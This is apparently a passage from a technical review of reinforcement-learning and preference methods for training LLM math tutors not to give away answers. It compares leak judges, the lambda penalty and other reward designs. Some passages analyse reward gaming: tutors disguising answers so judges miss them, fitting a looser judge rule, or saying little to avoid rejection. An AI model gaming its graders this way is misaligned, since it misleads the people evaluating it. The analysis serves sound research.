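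Kadir put the stages in the opposite order, with the rule-based checker first and a language model reading every message the checker passed. Either stage can block a message, so this arrangement catches more leaks and raises more false alarms. In a test with 800 tutor messages, the checker blocked 117 and the language model blocked another 219 of the remaining 683. On its own, the language model had caught all the leaks in Kadir's first set of 200 cases, with a specificity of 83%. In the second set, it caught 83 of the 100 disguised leaks, with a specificity of 96%, which was far better than the rules did.

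### How far judges agree with people

Published checks of LLM judges against people range from reassuring to alarming. Jin Zhao and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.81 between their judge and two human annotators for leaks by the tutor, on 30 examples. That is high, but the sample is small. If half the examples were leaks, a kappa of 0.81 would mean about three disagreements, and one more would lower it to roughly 0.73. The researchers also revised the judge's instructions until agreement was high. If they used the same 30 examples to do so, agreement on new ones is probably lower.

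*EduFair-Bench* tested its judge on a larger set of 180 tutor turns. The judge's agreement with the human consensus on leaks was 0.87, not far below the 0.93 among the annotators themselves. Here too, the researchers refined the rules by studying disagreements, apparently on the same 180 turns.

The judges in Kadir agreed much less. Three versions of Google's Gemini judged the same 480 conversations, in which a simulated student pressed the tutor for help it was not supposed to give. One judge flagged 275 conversations (57%), another 41 (9%) and the third 16 (3%). A majority flagged 42, but that total alone doesn't show how much the judges disagreed. The leak rate also depends on the voting rule. In Kadir's test with 599 replies, 30% of the tutor's original replies were flagged by a majority of the judges and 65% by at least one.

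Three people then rated 240 items from these conversations, and 236 of the items got a clear majority verdict. The panel of judges caught 5 of the 48 leaks that people found (a sensitivity of 0.104) and flagged only 2 of the 188 items that people considered harmless (a specificity of 0.989). The panel and the people agreed on 81% of the items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.14. With so few leaks, the sensitivity is uncertain and could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4% and 23%, though even at 23% the panel would miss more than three leaks in four.

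The human ratings were an unreliable standard because the raters agreed so little, and Kadir calls the comparison exploratory. It still affects how to read the panel's other results. Screening the tutor's messages reduced leaks according to both the panel and the human majority, but the panel found a larger reduction. The panel's count of leaking conversations fell from 42 to 8, or by about four fifths. In the smaller sample rated by humans, the leak rate fell from 27% to 13%, or by about half.

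The most likely reason for the gap between these studies is that their judges answered questions of different difficulty. People and machines can agree, after a little practice, on whether a message states that the answer is 60, because that is nearly a matter of fact. Kadir's raters had to decide whether a message went beyond what the tutor was allowed to do at that moment, which often depends on how far a hint narrows the student's thinking. *EduFair-Bench* shows that people can agree on a strict definition too, but its annotators had four workshops to settle what the definition meant. A high kappa on stated answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise partial leaks.

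Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues report how often their leak judges agree with people. Both groups use a different judge for the final test than for training, so a tutor can't score well just by fitting the quirks of its training judge. This makes the comparison between tutors fairer, but the two judges can still make the same mistakes because both are language models.

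### One model with two leak rates

A model's leak rate can depend heavily on how leaks are measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a leak rate of 29.3% in the 2025 test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and 92.9% in the October 2026 test by Macina and colleagues. Chance can't explain the gap, since the first figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points and the second has a 95% interval from 90.7% to 95.1%.

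Much was the same in the two tests. The same models played the tutor and the student, and the 494 problems of the later test appear to come from the 500 of the earlier one. These things differed:

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What the judge receives | The conversation | The conversation, the problem and the correct answer |
| What counts as a leak | The full answer at the outset, or the key steps without the student's involvement | Also the name of the key method before the student has attempted anything, even inside a question |
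| Tutor's instructions | Never reveal the answer | Never state the answer first, don't name the method before an attempt, and leave decisions to the student |
| Student's opening | An attempted solution in about half the conversations | First thoughts or questions about the problem |
| Most messages from the tutor | 8 | 11 |

Macina and colleagues give the 2026 rule for their training judge and no separate rule for the test, so they presumably used the same rule for both.

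Some of these differences can't explain much of the increase. If the tutor were equally likely to leak in every message, going from 8 messages to 11 would raise a leak rate of 29% to about 38%. The tutor's stricter instructions in 2026 should have reduced leaks, if they had any effect. The new rule is a more likely explanation. The 2025 judge would probably accept "What do you get when you factor out x?" as a hint, even as the tutor's opening message. The student's instructions also create more chances for the new rule to apply, because a student who opens with a question hasn't attempted anything yet.

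A large part of the gap could come from the change of judge rather than from the rule. Kadir's three judges produced rates from 3% to 57% on identical conversations, and the 2026 judge also had the correct answer to compare with the transcript.

The student's behaviour can change the leak rate just as much. Jin Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a tutor on 240 word problems, with the same instructions and the same two-stage detector throughout. The tutor leaked the answer in 14% of conversations when they prompted a simulated student to extract it, and in 82% when they trained a student to do so. In 61% of conversations, the prompted student forgot its role and solved the problem itself, which ended the conversation before the tutor could leak anything.

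Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper scores one set of transcripts under both rules. Having both judges score the same transcripts under each rule would separate the effect of the rule from that of the judge, and would take little work because the conversations already exist. Separating the effects of the two sets of instructions would require new conversations, because a tutor or student with different instructions produces a different transcript.

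## How does a reward penalise leaking, and what does the penalty do?

A judge's verdict can influence training only if it is part of the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract a fixed amount, λ (lambda), from the reward of any conversation a judge rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor with six values of λ from 0 to 1.5 and changed nothing else in the method, so their results show fairly directly what the penalty changes.

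### From a conversation to a number

Each training conversation covers one mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, which the tutor has to work out itself. The student opens about half of the conversations with an attempted solution, and the tutor opens the rest. The tutor can end a conversation before the limit of 16 messages.

The simulated student is then tested on the same problem eight times (K = 8 in the paper), which gives the solve rate, r_sol. During the test, the student can see the whole conversation and is instructed to write a full solution that would be complete without it. A student who has been given the solution can therefore copy it out. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose paper *UCO* proposes a rival way of training tutors, object that a reward like this can't distinguish a student who understands from one who repeats the tutor's answer.

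The reward uses the student's solve rate after the conversation, not the improvement. This makes no difference to GRPO, because all eight conversations in a group concern the same problem, so the student's starting solve rate cancels out when GRPO compares their rewards.

The other part of the reward comes from the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, which gives two verdicts on leaking and two on the tutor's manner. If all four are favourable, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is then:

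r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

The tutor's reward is the solve rate if the conversation is accepted, because the second term is then zero, and the solve rate minus λ if it is rejected. With λ = 0.75, a rejection lowers the reward by as much as six of the student's eight answers changing from correct to wrong.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected conversation receives only −λ. With λ = 1, a rejected conversation always receives −1 under the hard version, whereas under the ordinary formula it receives 0 if the student always succeeds afterwards and −1 if the student always fails.

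The tutor also gains 0.1 for ending a conversation before the limit and loses 0.5 if a message runs so long that it gets cut off. Neither adjustment concerns leaks, but the 0.1 bonus is almost as large as the 0.125 for one more right answer in eight. The bonus might slightly favour giving the answer away, since a tutor that has done so has little reason to continue.

### The penalty covers more than leaks

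Under the instructions about the tutor's manner, the judge must reject a conversation if the tutor's messages are too long, if the tutor talks much more than the student, if anyone switches out of English, if the exchange seems unnatural, or if a message is empty or breaks off. These faults have nothing to do with disclosure, but any of them incurs the full penalty λ, the same as giving away the answer. The tutor can even lose λ because of the student, since the instructions' example of an unnatural exchange is a student who suddenly brings up personal problems.

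A tutor that works through a whole solution usually writes a long message, so both the leak instructions and the length rule count against it. Some of the fall in leaks may therefore come from the length rule, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't report a run with only the leak judge. The length rule could also discourage good teaching, since it may penalise the fuller explanations that the leak instructions allow for a student who is stuck.

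Requiring four favourable verdicts also makes a good conversation more likely to fail. If each verdict has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good conversation, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four verdicts are favourable is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. The tutor therefore loses λ in about 18.5% of its good conversations. With λ = 1, this lowers a good tutor's reward by an average of about 0.185 per conversation, equivalent to about one and a half of the student's eight answers.

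The four verdicts aren't independent, because one model gives them all and reads each set of instructions twice. If the two readings always agreed and only the two sets of instructions produced separate errors, the figure would be 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. If all four verdicts always went wrong together, it would be 5%. But the same dependence makes the panel worse at catching leaks, since a second reading adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they use several judges to avoid fitting the tutor to one judge model, but taking four verdicts from one model does little to prevent that.

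### A worked example

Suppose the tutor holds four conversations about one problem. In two of them it tells the student how to solve the problem, and the student then gets 100% and 87.5% of the test answers right. The judges reject both. In the other two it guides the student, who gets 50% and 25% right, and the judges accept both. GRPO compares each reward with the average of the four:

| Conversation | Solve rate | Verdict | Reward at λ = 0 | Difference from average | Reward at λ = 1 | Difference from average |
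|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling, first | 1.000 | Rejected | 1.000 | +0.344 | 0.000 | −0.156 |
| Telling, second | 0.875 | Rejected | 0.875 | +0.219 | −0.125 | −0.281 |
| Guiding, first | 0.500 | Accepted | 0.500 | −0.156 | 0.500 | +0.344 |
| Guiding, second | 0.250 | Accepted | 0.250 | −0.406 | 0.250 | +0.094 |

GRPO then divides these differences, called *advantages*, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes their size but not their sign. At λ = 0 both telling conversations have positive advantages, so training makes the tutor more likely to tell. At λ = 1 all four signs reverse, so training makes the tutor more likely to guide. At λ = 0.5 the first telling conversation and the first guiding conversation both earn 0.5, so training reinforces them equally.

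After the second guiding conversation, the student got 25% right, about what it manages without a tutor on an average problem in the set, so the conversation may have taught it nothing. At λ = 1 training still reinforces the conversation, because competing conversations scored lower once the penalty applied. A penalty can therefore favour an unhelpful tutor that follows the rules, and only the solve rate counteracts this.

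The penalty has no effect when the judges reject every conversation in a group. Subtracting λ from every reward also lowers the average by λ, so the advantages are the same as with no penalty. Training then favours whichever rejected conversation produced the most right answers, which will often be the one that told the student the answer most clearly. Such groups would be common for a tutor that starts with a leak rate of 93%, but very rare for one that starts at 29%. The hard version avoids the problem by giving every rejected conversation the same reward, so the tutor learns nothing from such a group.

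### When guiding pays better than telling

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't work out how large λ has to be, but a break-even point follows from averaging their formula. Let s_T and s_G be the student's average solve rates after telling and after guiding, and let q_T and q_G be the shares of telling and guiding conversations that the judges reject. A rejection always costs λ, so the average rewards are:

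- telling: s_T − λ × q_T
- guiding: s_G − λ × q_G

Guiding earns more when s_G − λ × q_G > s_T − λ × q_T. Rearranging gives:

λ × (q_T − q_G) > s_T − s_G

For guiding to earn more reward than telling, the penalty λ multiplied by the difference in rejection rates must exceed the gain in solve rate from telling. In the worked example, the average solve rate is 0.9375 with telling and 0.375 with guiding, a difference of 0.5625. With perfect judges, who reject all telling and no guiding, any λ above 0.5625 is enough.

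Imperfect judges raise the threshold. If they catch 95% of telling and wrongly reject 18.5% of guiding, λ has to exceed 0.5625 / 0.765, or about 0.74. If the tutor disguises telling so that the judges catch only 40% of it, λ has to exceed about 2.6. If the judges reject disguised telling no more often than guiding, no penalty is large enough.

The threshold is also higher on problems where guiding usually fails, because telling adds more there than on problems where a couple of questions are enough to get the student to the answer. As λ rises, leaks should therefore disappear first where guidance works and persist where the student stays stuck. This remains a prediction, because Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues don't break down leaks by difficulty.

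Macina and colleagues argue more broadly that the two parts of the reward conflict, and that the tutor's quality depends on the balance between them. The inequality shows why this balance is delicate, since a λ that suits one student, judge and set of problems may be too small or needlessly large for another.

The hard version needs much less tuning. With perfect judges, a tutor that tells the answer always gets a reward of −λ, while one that guides the student gets the solve rate, which is at least zero. Any positive λ therefore gives guiding the higher reward, no matter how many right answers telling would have produced.

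### What happened at each value of λ

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested every tutor on the same 500 problems they used for the untrained models, and again used Gemma3-27B to judge leaks. The last column shows the tutor's average reply score from MathTutorBench's teaching-quality model, which was not used in the reward.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Leak rate | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
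| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.5, with private reasoning | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0, with private reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
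| Judges' verdicts only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The λ = 0 tutor, whose reward did not penalise leaks, leaked three times as often as the untrained model. When asked to help find the sum of all solutions to an equation with an expression in x raised to a power, it worked through every case and gave the total, 3, in its first message. With this tutor, the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 points, the largest gain of any trained tutor.

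That gain probably reflects the tutor's mathematical ability more than its teaching. The student starts at about 25%, so a gain of 36 points takes it to roughly 60%. Qwen2.5-7B solves 66% of these problems by itself, so a student who merely copied the tutor's answers would score close to that.

A modest penalty of λ = 0.5 cut the leak rate from 89.5% to 25.1% and reduced the gain in solve rate by only 5.3 points. This fits the inequality. The λ = 1.5 tutor's gain was 15 points below that of the λ = 0 tutor, so telling was worth roughly 0.15 in solve rate on average. If the judges rejected 90% of telling and 20% of guiding, which is a guess, any λ above about 0.21 would give guiding a higher reward than telling on an average problem.

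However, the difference between 25.1% and the untrained model's 29.3% is within the margin of error. At λ = 0.5, the penalty mainly prevented the extra leaks that the solve-rate reward would otherwise have caused. Larger penalties were needed to remove most of the leaks that the model had started with. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the leak rate by another 20 percentage points, but it also reduced the gain by 9.7 points. Some of that lost gain probably came from copying.

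The λ = 1.5 tutor is the best evidence that a penalised tutor can still help. It leaked in 5.4% of conversations. Even if each leak had taken the student from certain failure to certain success, leaks would account for only 5.4 points of its 21.2-point gain. At least 15.8 points must have come from conversations where the judge found no leak, which is more than the untrained tutor's entire gain of 11.3. But some of those points may have come from hints that solved most of the problem without the judge flagging them, as a printed conversation between the λ = 0.75 tutor and a student about a calculator suggests.

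### Why the middle of the range is uneven

A larger penalty did not always mean fewer leaks. The leak rate rose from 10.6% at λ = 0.75 to 18.4% at λ = 1.0, then fell to 15.1% at λ = 1.25. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 did worse on all three measures than those trained with 0.75 and 1.25. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to trade student success against teaching quality, which is true between the lowest and highest penalties but not at every step between them.

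The rise at λ = 1.0 is more likely to come from differences between training runs than from the particular test conversations. It is 7.8 percentage points, and with 500 test conversations per tutor, the margin of error on such a difference is about 4 points. Training samples its conversations at random, so two runs with the same λ can produce different tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness can make training unstable, but they report only one result for each setting, so the variation between runs can't be measured.

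The arithmetic of GRPO also suggests that large values of λ should behave alike. Because the solve rate lies between 0 and 1, once λ is greater than 1 every rejected conversation gets a reward below zero and every accepted one gets zero or more. Increasing λ further can't change their order, leaving aside the small adjustments for format and length. It doesn't change the advantages much either. In the worked example, the best guiding conversation has an advantage of 1.31 at λ = 1.25 and 1.24 at λ = 1.5, after dividing by the standard deviation. Yet the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 leaked in 15.1% of conversations, and the one trained with λ = 1.5 leaked in 5.4%. λ alone seems unlikely to produce that difference, and random variation between training runs probably accounts for a good part of it.

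This matters when choosing a λ from the table, because the apparent advantage of 0.75 over 1.0 might not appear in a second run. Repeating all six settings twice more to check would cost only around $4,800, since each run took four graphics processors about 48 hours and cost about $400.

### Stricter versions of the reward

With the hard version at λ = 1.0, the tutor leaked the answer in 5.3% of conversations, compared with 18.4% under the ordinary penalty of the same size. The solve rate also rose much less, by 12.6 points instead of 24.7. One possible reason is that all rejected conversations earn the same reward, so the tutor can learn what helps the student only from conversations that the judges accept.

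Private reasoning complicates that explanation. Before each message, some tutors could write notes that the student never saw. In one printed conversation, a student had miscalculated the size of the circle needed to contain every possible roll of two dice. The tutor noted privately that the student had the largest distance wrong, then only asked the student to check it again. With such notes, the hard version's gain rose from 12.6 to 20.5 points and its leak rate rose slightly. With the ordinary penalty at λ = 1.5, however, adding notes reduced the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that private reasoning slightly improves performance, but only the teaching score improved in both of these comparisons.

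Another run dropped the solve rate from the reward, so the tutor only had to satisfy the judges. This tutor leaked least of all, in 3.4% of conversations, but its student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. The reward gave no credit for helping the student, and the safest way to avoid an objection is to say little. The tutor still earned a higher teaching score than the one with λ = 1.25, 3.9 against 3.6, although its student gained about a quarter as much. Google's LearnLM tutors also combine very few leaks with small gains. A low leak rate and replies that judges rate well evidently don't guarantee that a tutor helps the student solve the problem.

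### Learning from fixed examples instead

Reinforcement learning is complicated to set up, but the judges' verdicts can be used in simpler ways. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried two on the same model. They took 30% of the training problems and generated eight conversations for each. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learned to imitate about 14,000 examples that the judges had accepted. In *multi-turn direct preference optimisation* (MDPO), it learned from 36,000 pairs of conversations. Each pair was about a single problem, and training made the conversation with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely.

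Neither SFT nor MDPO reduced leaks. The SFT tutor leaked in 36.0% of conversations and the MDPO tutor in 35.6%, compared with 29.3% before training. The solve rate rose by 8.9 points with the SFT tutor and 16.4 points with the MDPO tutor. SocraticLM, an existing tutor trained on 35,000 synthetic mathematics dialogues, leaked in 40.4% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 15.9 points. All three specialised tutors leaked more than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own table, although their paper describes these tutors as leaking less.

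On their account, the main difference is whose conversations the tutor learns from. A fixed set of examples covers only the situations that arose when it was generated. As training changes the tutor's messages, the student replies differently, and the tutor meets situations that the examples don't cover. In reinforcement learning, the tutor keeps holding new conversations, so the judges can penalise its current leaks. The number of examples doesn't seem to be the reason, because each reinforcement-learning run used only about 20% of the training problems.

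There are other possible reasons. SFT shows the model only acceptable conversations, so the model sees no examples of what to avoid. MDPO may sometimes have favoured leaks, because the total reward used to rank the pairs includes the solve rate. When the judges had rejected both conversations in a pair, the one with the higher solve rate would have ranked higher, and that will often have been the one in which the tutor told the student more. A fairer test of MDPO would rank the conversations in each pair by the judges' verdicts first and use the solve rate only to break ties.

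The SFT tutor looks much better when judged only on single replies. In MathTutorBench's basic test of scaffolding, the teaching-quality model scored its reply higher than a human teacher's 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 and 37% for the untrained model. Over whole conversations, though, the SFT tutor leaked more than twice as often as the λ = 1.25 tutor.

### Does the tutor get worse at mathematics?

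A tutor has to solve a problem before it can guide anyone through it, and training a model for one purpose can damage its other abilities. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checked this with MMLU, which tests general knowledge, GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and MATH500, which has harder problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
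| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 77.9 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 77.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 |
| Hard version, with private reasoning | 77.1 | 85.3 | 76.8 |
| SFT | 79.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| MDPO | 78.0 | 87.0 | 76.4 |

The reinforcement-learning tutors stayed within two points of the original model on every test. That is better than SFT, which lost over seven points on GSM8K and over nine on MATH500, but no better than MDPO, which lost nothing.

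But the table covers only the hard version. On MathTutorBench's own test of problem solving, the tutors trained with the ordinary penalty lost some ability. The untrained model solved 87% of the problems, the λ = 1.25 tutor 83% and the λ = 0.75 tutor 79%. The λ = 0 tutor, which solved problems for the student during training, scored 86%. The claim that penalised training preserves a model's reasoning is therefore only partly right.

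The penalty also didn't make the tutor better at diagnosing mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 0.39 for locating the error in a student's solution, while the λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.25 tutors scored 0.36 and 0.35. For correcting errors, all three scored 0.05 or less. The SFT tutor did better on both tasks, with 0.45 and 0.10. The reward doesn't directly measure whether the tutor finds the student's mistake, and a tutor that can't find it has to guide by asking general questions.

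### How far the results carry over

All of these tutors learned from one simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested them on the same one. A tutor could learn to handle this model's errors and do worse with another student. The simulated student is also unusually cooperative, because its instructions say that a test will follow and that it does best to work with the teacher. They give it no reason to press for the answer, lose interest or give up.

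The problems are all in mathematics, each with one numerical answer, and were chosen so that the student could solve them between 1% and 60% of the time. Essays and design exercises have no answer key from which to compute a solve rate, and for these tasks it would be harder to define what counts as giving the answer away. No human learner took part at any stage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a proper measure of learning would be a later test of whether students can apply what they learned elsewhere.

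Other researchers have reused the reward, but they haven't properly tested whether the penalty's effect can be reproduced. Wei and colleagues used the λ = 1.25 tutor as a baseline for their own method, but copied its published results into their main comparison. In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained several tutors with the same formula and student, using λ = 0.75, and added a reward for the quality of the tutor's private reasoning. A tutor based on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B and trained without the added reward leaked in 18% of its replies, and its student gained 28.1 points. They report no leak rate for Qwen3-8B before training, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed.

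Lee, Bae and colleagues also list a Qwen2.5-7B tutor that leaked in 30% of replies and raised the solve rate by 12 points. Those figures are almost the same as the untrained model's in the 2025 test, and far from the 10.6% and 25.3 points that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues obtained with λ = 0.75. The two sets of results are not comparable, so the gap does not show a failure to reproduce the effect. Lee, Bae and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and counted leaks by reply instead of by conversation. They also name no reward for this tutor, so it may not have had the same training.

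In the most informative retest, Macina and colleagues ran a released version of the 2025 tutor through their own test in 2026. The model was trained with GRPO and no human-labelled data, according to its release page, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, which doesn't give its λ. Under the stricter rule and the newer judge, TutorRL-7B leaked in 83% of conversations, against 93% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The judge also rated its teaching only slightly higher, at 2.26 out of 5 against 1.92.

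By this standard, the penalty raised the share of conversations without a leak from 7% to 17%. The reductions in leaking were larger in the 2025 test, where the leak rate fell by more than a third for every tutor trained with λ = 0.75 or more, and by four fifths for the one with λ = 1.5. The results probably differ because the tutor learned to satisfy the looser rule it was trained on, though tutors also received different instructions in the 2026 test, which may explain part of the difference.

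## What other leak penalties have been tried, and which backfired?

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract their leak penalty from the reward for a whole conversation. Others discourage leaks at a different point in training. Some rank one reply above another, some include leakage as one of several scores, some reward good private reasoning, and one group counts forbidden words in each message. Only the forbidden-word count appears to have made leaks more common, and the evidence is weak.

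### Ranking one reply above another

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same student message, one preferred and one not. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), the single-reply relative of the MDPO that failed to reduce leaks for Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. For a guiding reply g and a telling reply t, training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(t)/π₀(t)) ] )

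Here π is the probability of a reply under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the guiding reply, g, becomes more likely than it was at the start and the telling reply, t, becomes less likely. β controls how soon the loss levels off. If the model becomes ten times as likely to write g and a tenth as likely to write t, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.49 when β is 0.1, and to 0.10 when β is 0.5. A low β therefore leaves more to gain from moving further from the starting model.

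Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, built preference pairs without human labels. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in conversations about biology questions. With each tutor reply, it also labelled the student's answer, its own action as tutor and the progress on the current subproblem. A smaller model, already fine-tuned on similar conversations, replied to the same student messages and produced the same kinds of labels. If any of its labels differed from GPT-4's, GPT-4's reply became the preferred one. The 600 conversations for this stage produced 4,921 training items.

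The rule ranks GPT-4's replies above the smaller model's, which doesn't always mean ranking guidance above giving the answer. GPT-4 had the option of supplying the solution after a student had failed several times, so in some pairs the preferred reply may be the one that discloses it.

Preference training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the labels from 64% to 77%. But a model can label its action a hint and then write a reply that gives the answer away. Sonkar and colleagues therefore also measured *perplexity*, which is higher the less likely a model finds a text. At points where the tutor's correct action was a hint, GPT-4 wrote a premature solution for comparison:

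| Training | Llama, hint | Llama, solution | Mistral, hint | Mistral, solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.77 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 5.51 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 | 1.86 | 5.49 |

In Sonkar and colleagues' figures, nearly all of the drop in the likelihood of solutions came from ordinary fine-tuning, and DPO only made hints slightly more likely. They nevertheless credit this preference training with a dramatic shift towards guidance. They report no leak rate for conversations.

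Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each reply instead of trusting one model to write the better one. At each point in a set of MathDial conversations they collected four candidates, from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. The score of a candidate was:

s = w × y + (1 − w) × r

In this formula, y is a separate model's predicted probability that the student will answer the tutor's next question correctly, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the reply out of ten, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rating instructions list six qualities, including withholding the final answer. With w at 0.5, two candidate replies formed a pair if their scores differed by more than 0.1, which produced 9,662 training pairs. With this weighting, a reply that raises the student's predicted chance by 0.3 can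 lose about three points out of ten on the rating and still have the same score.

Llama 3.1 8B withheld the final answer in 94% of its replies before any training and in 99% after learning to imitate GPT-4o. Preference training had almost no room to improve this figure, which stayed at 99%, but it raised the predicted chance of a correct next answer from 47% to 65%.

One example shows how it may have done that. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student must find her profit on 50 dozen. GPT-4o told a confused student that half a dozen cost $25 and made a profit of $5, then asked for the total. Scarlatos and colleagues observe that this gives away half of the solution, yet the reply was rated ten out of ten. The preference-trained tutor asked only what 50 divided by 2 is. That reply was also rated ten, and the student's predicted chance of answering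 correctly was 0.84, compared with 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply. The trained tutor disclosed less, but it still chose the operation for the student. Since y depends on what the tutor asks next, a tutor can raise it by asking something easier. Scarlatos and colleagues found, however, that most of the trained tutor's questions required more than simple arithmetic.

The pairs that most directly target leaks come from Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a mistaken solution, and GPT-4.1 rewrote it to be worse in one of five ways, one of which was revealing the answer. There appear to be five pairs for each of 5,878 mistaken solutions, or 29,390 in total, so about a fifth contrast a reply that withholds the answer with one that reveals it. Petukhova and colleagues argue that a single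 reward for a whole conversation makes it hard to control how much a tutor reveals separately from its other habits, and pairs like these are a sensible response. But their rule lets the tutor give the answer to a substep, so it would probably allow GPT-4o's $5. Their automatic evaluation also has no separate score for revealing the answer, so the effect on leaks is unknown.

All these methods score a reply by itself or by the student's next answer. Adak and colleagues describe a method by Shi et al. (2026) that also continues the conversation from a candidate reply and counts the later results too. This method can reward a question that helps only three messages later, but it can also reward a leak if the result is simply a right answer. Adak and colleagues warn that such methods rely more heavily on simulated students and reward models.

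### Averaging a leak score with other scores

A reward can score other aspects of tutoring as well as withholding answers. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, use eight scores: accuracy, leak control, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition (reflection on one's own reasoning), adaptation to the student and emotional support. They first trained their tutor, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate 193,000 dialogue samples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 played the tutor. They then used reinforcement learning with groups of eight conversations. The judge was a Qwen3-32B model that they had trained on 803,000 conversation ratings from Gemini-3-Pro.

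The judge counts a decisive calculation as a leak if the student has not yet had a fair chance to reason. It also penalises hints so specific that the student has only to verify them. It allows direct explanation once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or explicitly asks for one. Each score is rounded to one of five levels and reduced slightly if the conversation runs longer than the shortest completed one in its group. The advantage for score k, and then the overall advantage, are:

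A_k = (r_k − group average of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

A = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₈) / 8

Dividing each score by its standard deviation before averaging prevents the most variable score from dominating. Suppose one conversation scores 0.7 for leak control and 0.9 for metacognition, while another scores 0.9 and 0.1. A plain average favours the first conversation, 0.8 to 0.5, because the metacognition scores are further apart. If the two scores are normalised separately first, each conversation gets +1 on one and −1 on the other, so they tie.

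Chang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Their own judge gave these scores out of 100, where a higher leak-control score means less leaking:

| Training | Leak control | Average of all eight | Rounds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| Imitation | 75.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Adding separate normalisation | 84.7 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
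| Adding rounding | 84.7 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Adding the length penalty | 89.3 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Basic reinforcement learning raised the average score by seven points even though leak control fell by almost two, partly because the metacognition score rose from 57.9 to 90.8. Conversations also more than doubled in length, which gave the tutor more chances to leak, so it may have leaked less per message. The effect of separate normalisation is clearer, because leak control rose by more than ten points while conversation length hardly changed. The final gain came from the length penalty, probably in part because the tutor had fewer messages in which to leak.

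An outside judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the untrained model at 41.1 for leak control and the finished tutor at 76.5. The gain was larger than under the training judge, so the tutor did not merely fit that judge's quirks. These scores can't be converted into leak rates because a conversation can earn an intermediate score.

Separate normalisation gives leak control an equal share of the reward, which is only an eighth. For example, a conversation that leaks might score 0.1 for leak control and 0.9 on the other seven scores, while one that doesn't leak scores 0.9 for leak control and 0.7 on the rest. The leaking conversation ranks higher on the plain average, with 0.8 against 0.725. If these two are the whole group, separate normalisation turns the leaking conversation's leak-control score into −1 and its other seven scores into +1, which average to an advantage of +0.75. Subtracting a leak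 penalty of more than 0.075 from its plain average would reverse the order. A pass-or-fail gate would put the leaking conversation last however good its other scores were.

Real models can also have a high average score despite weak leak control. GPT-5.1 scored only 51.6 for leak control under the outside judge, but averaged 85.7 over all eight scores, slightly above the trained tutor's 84.2.

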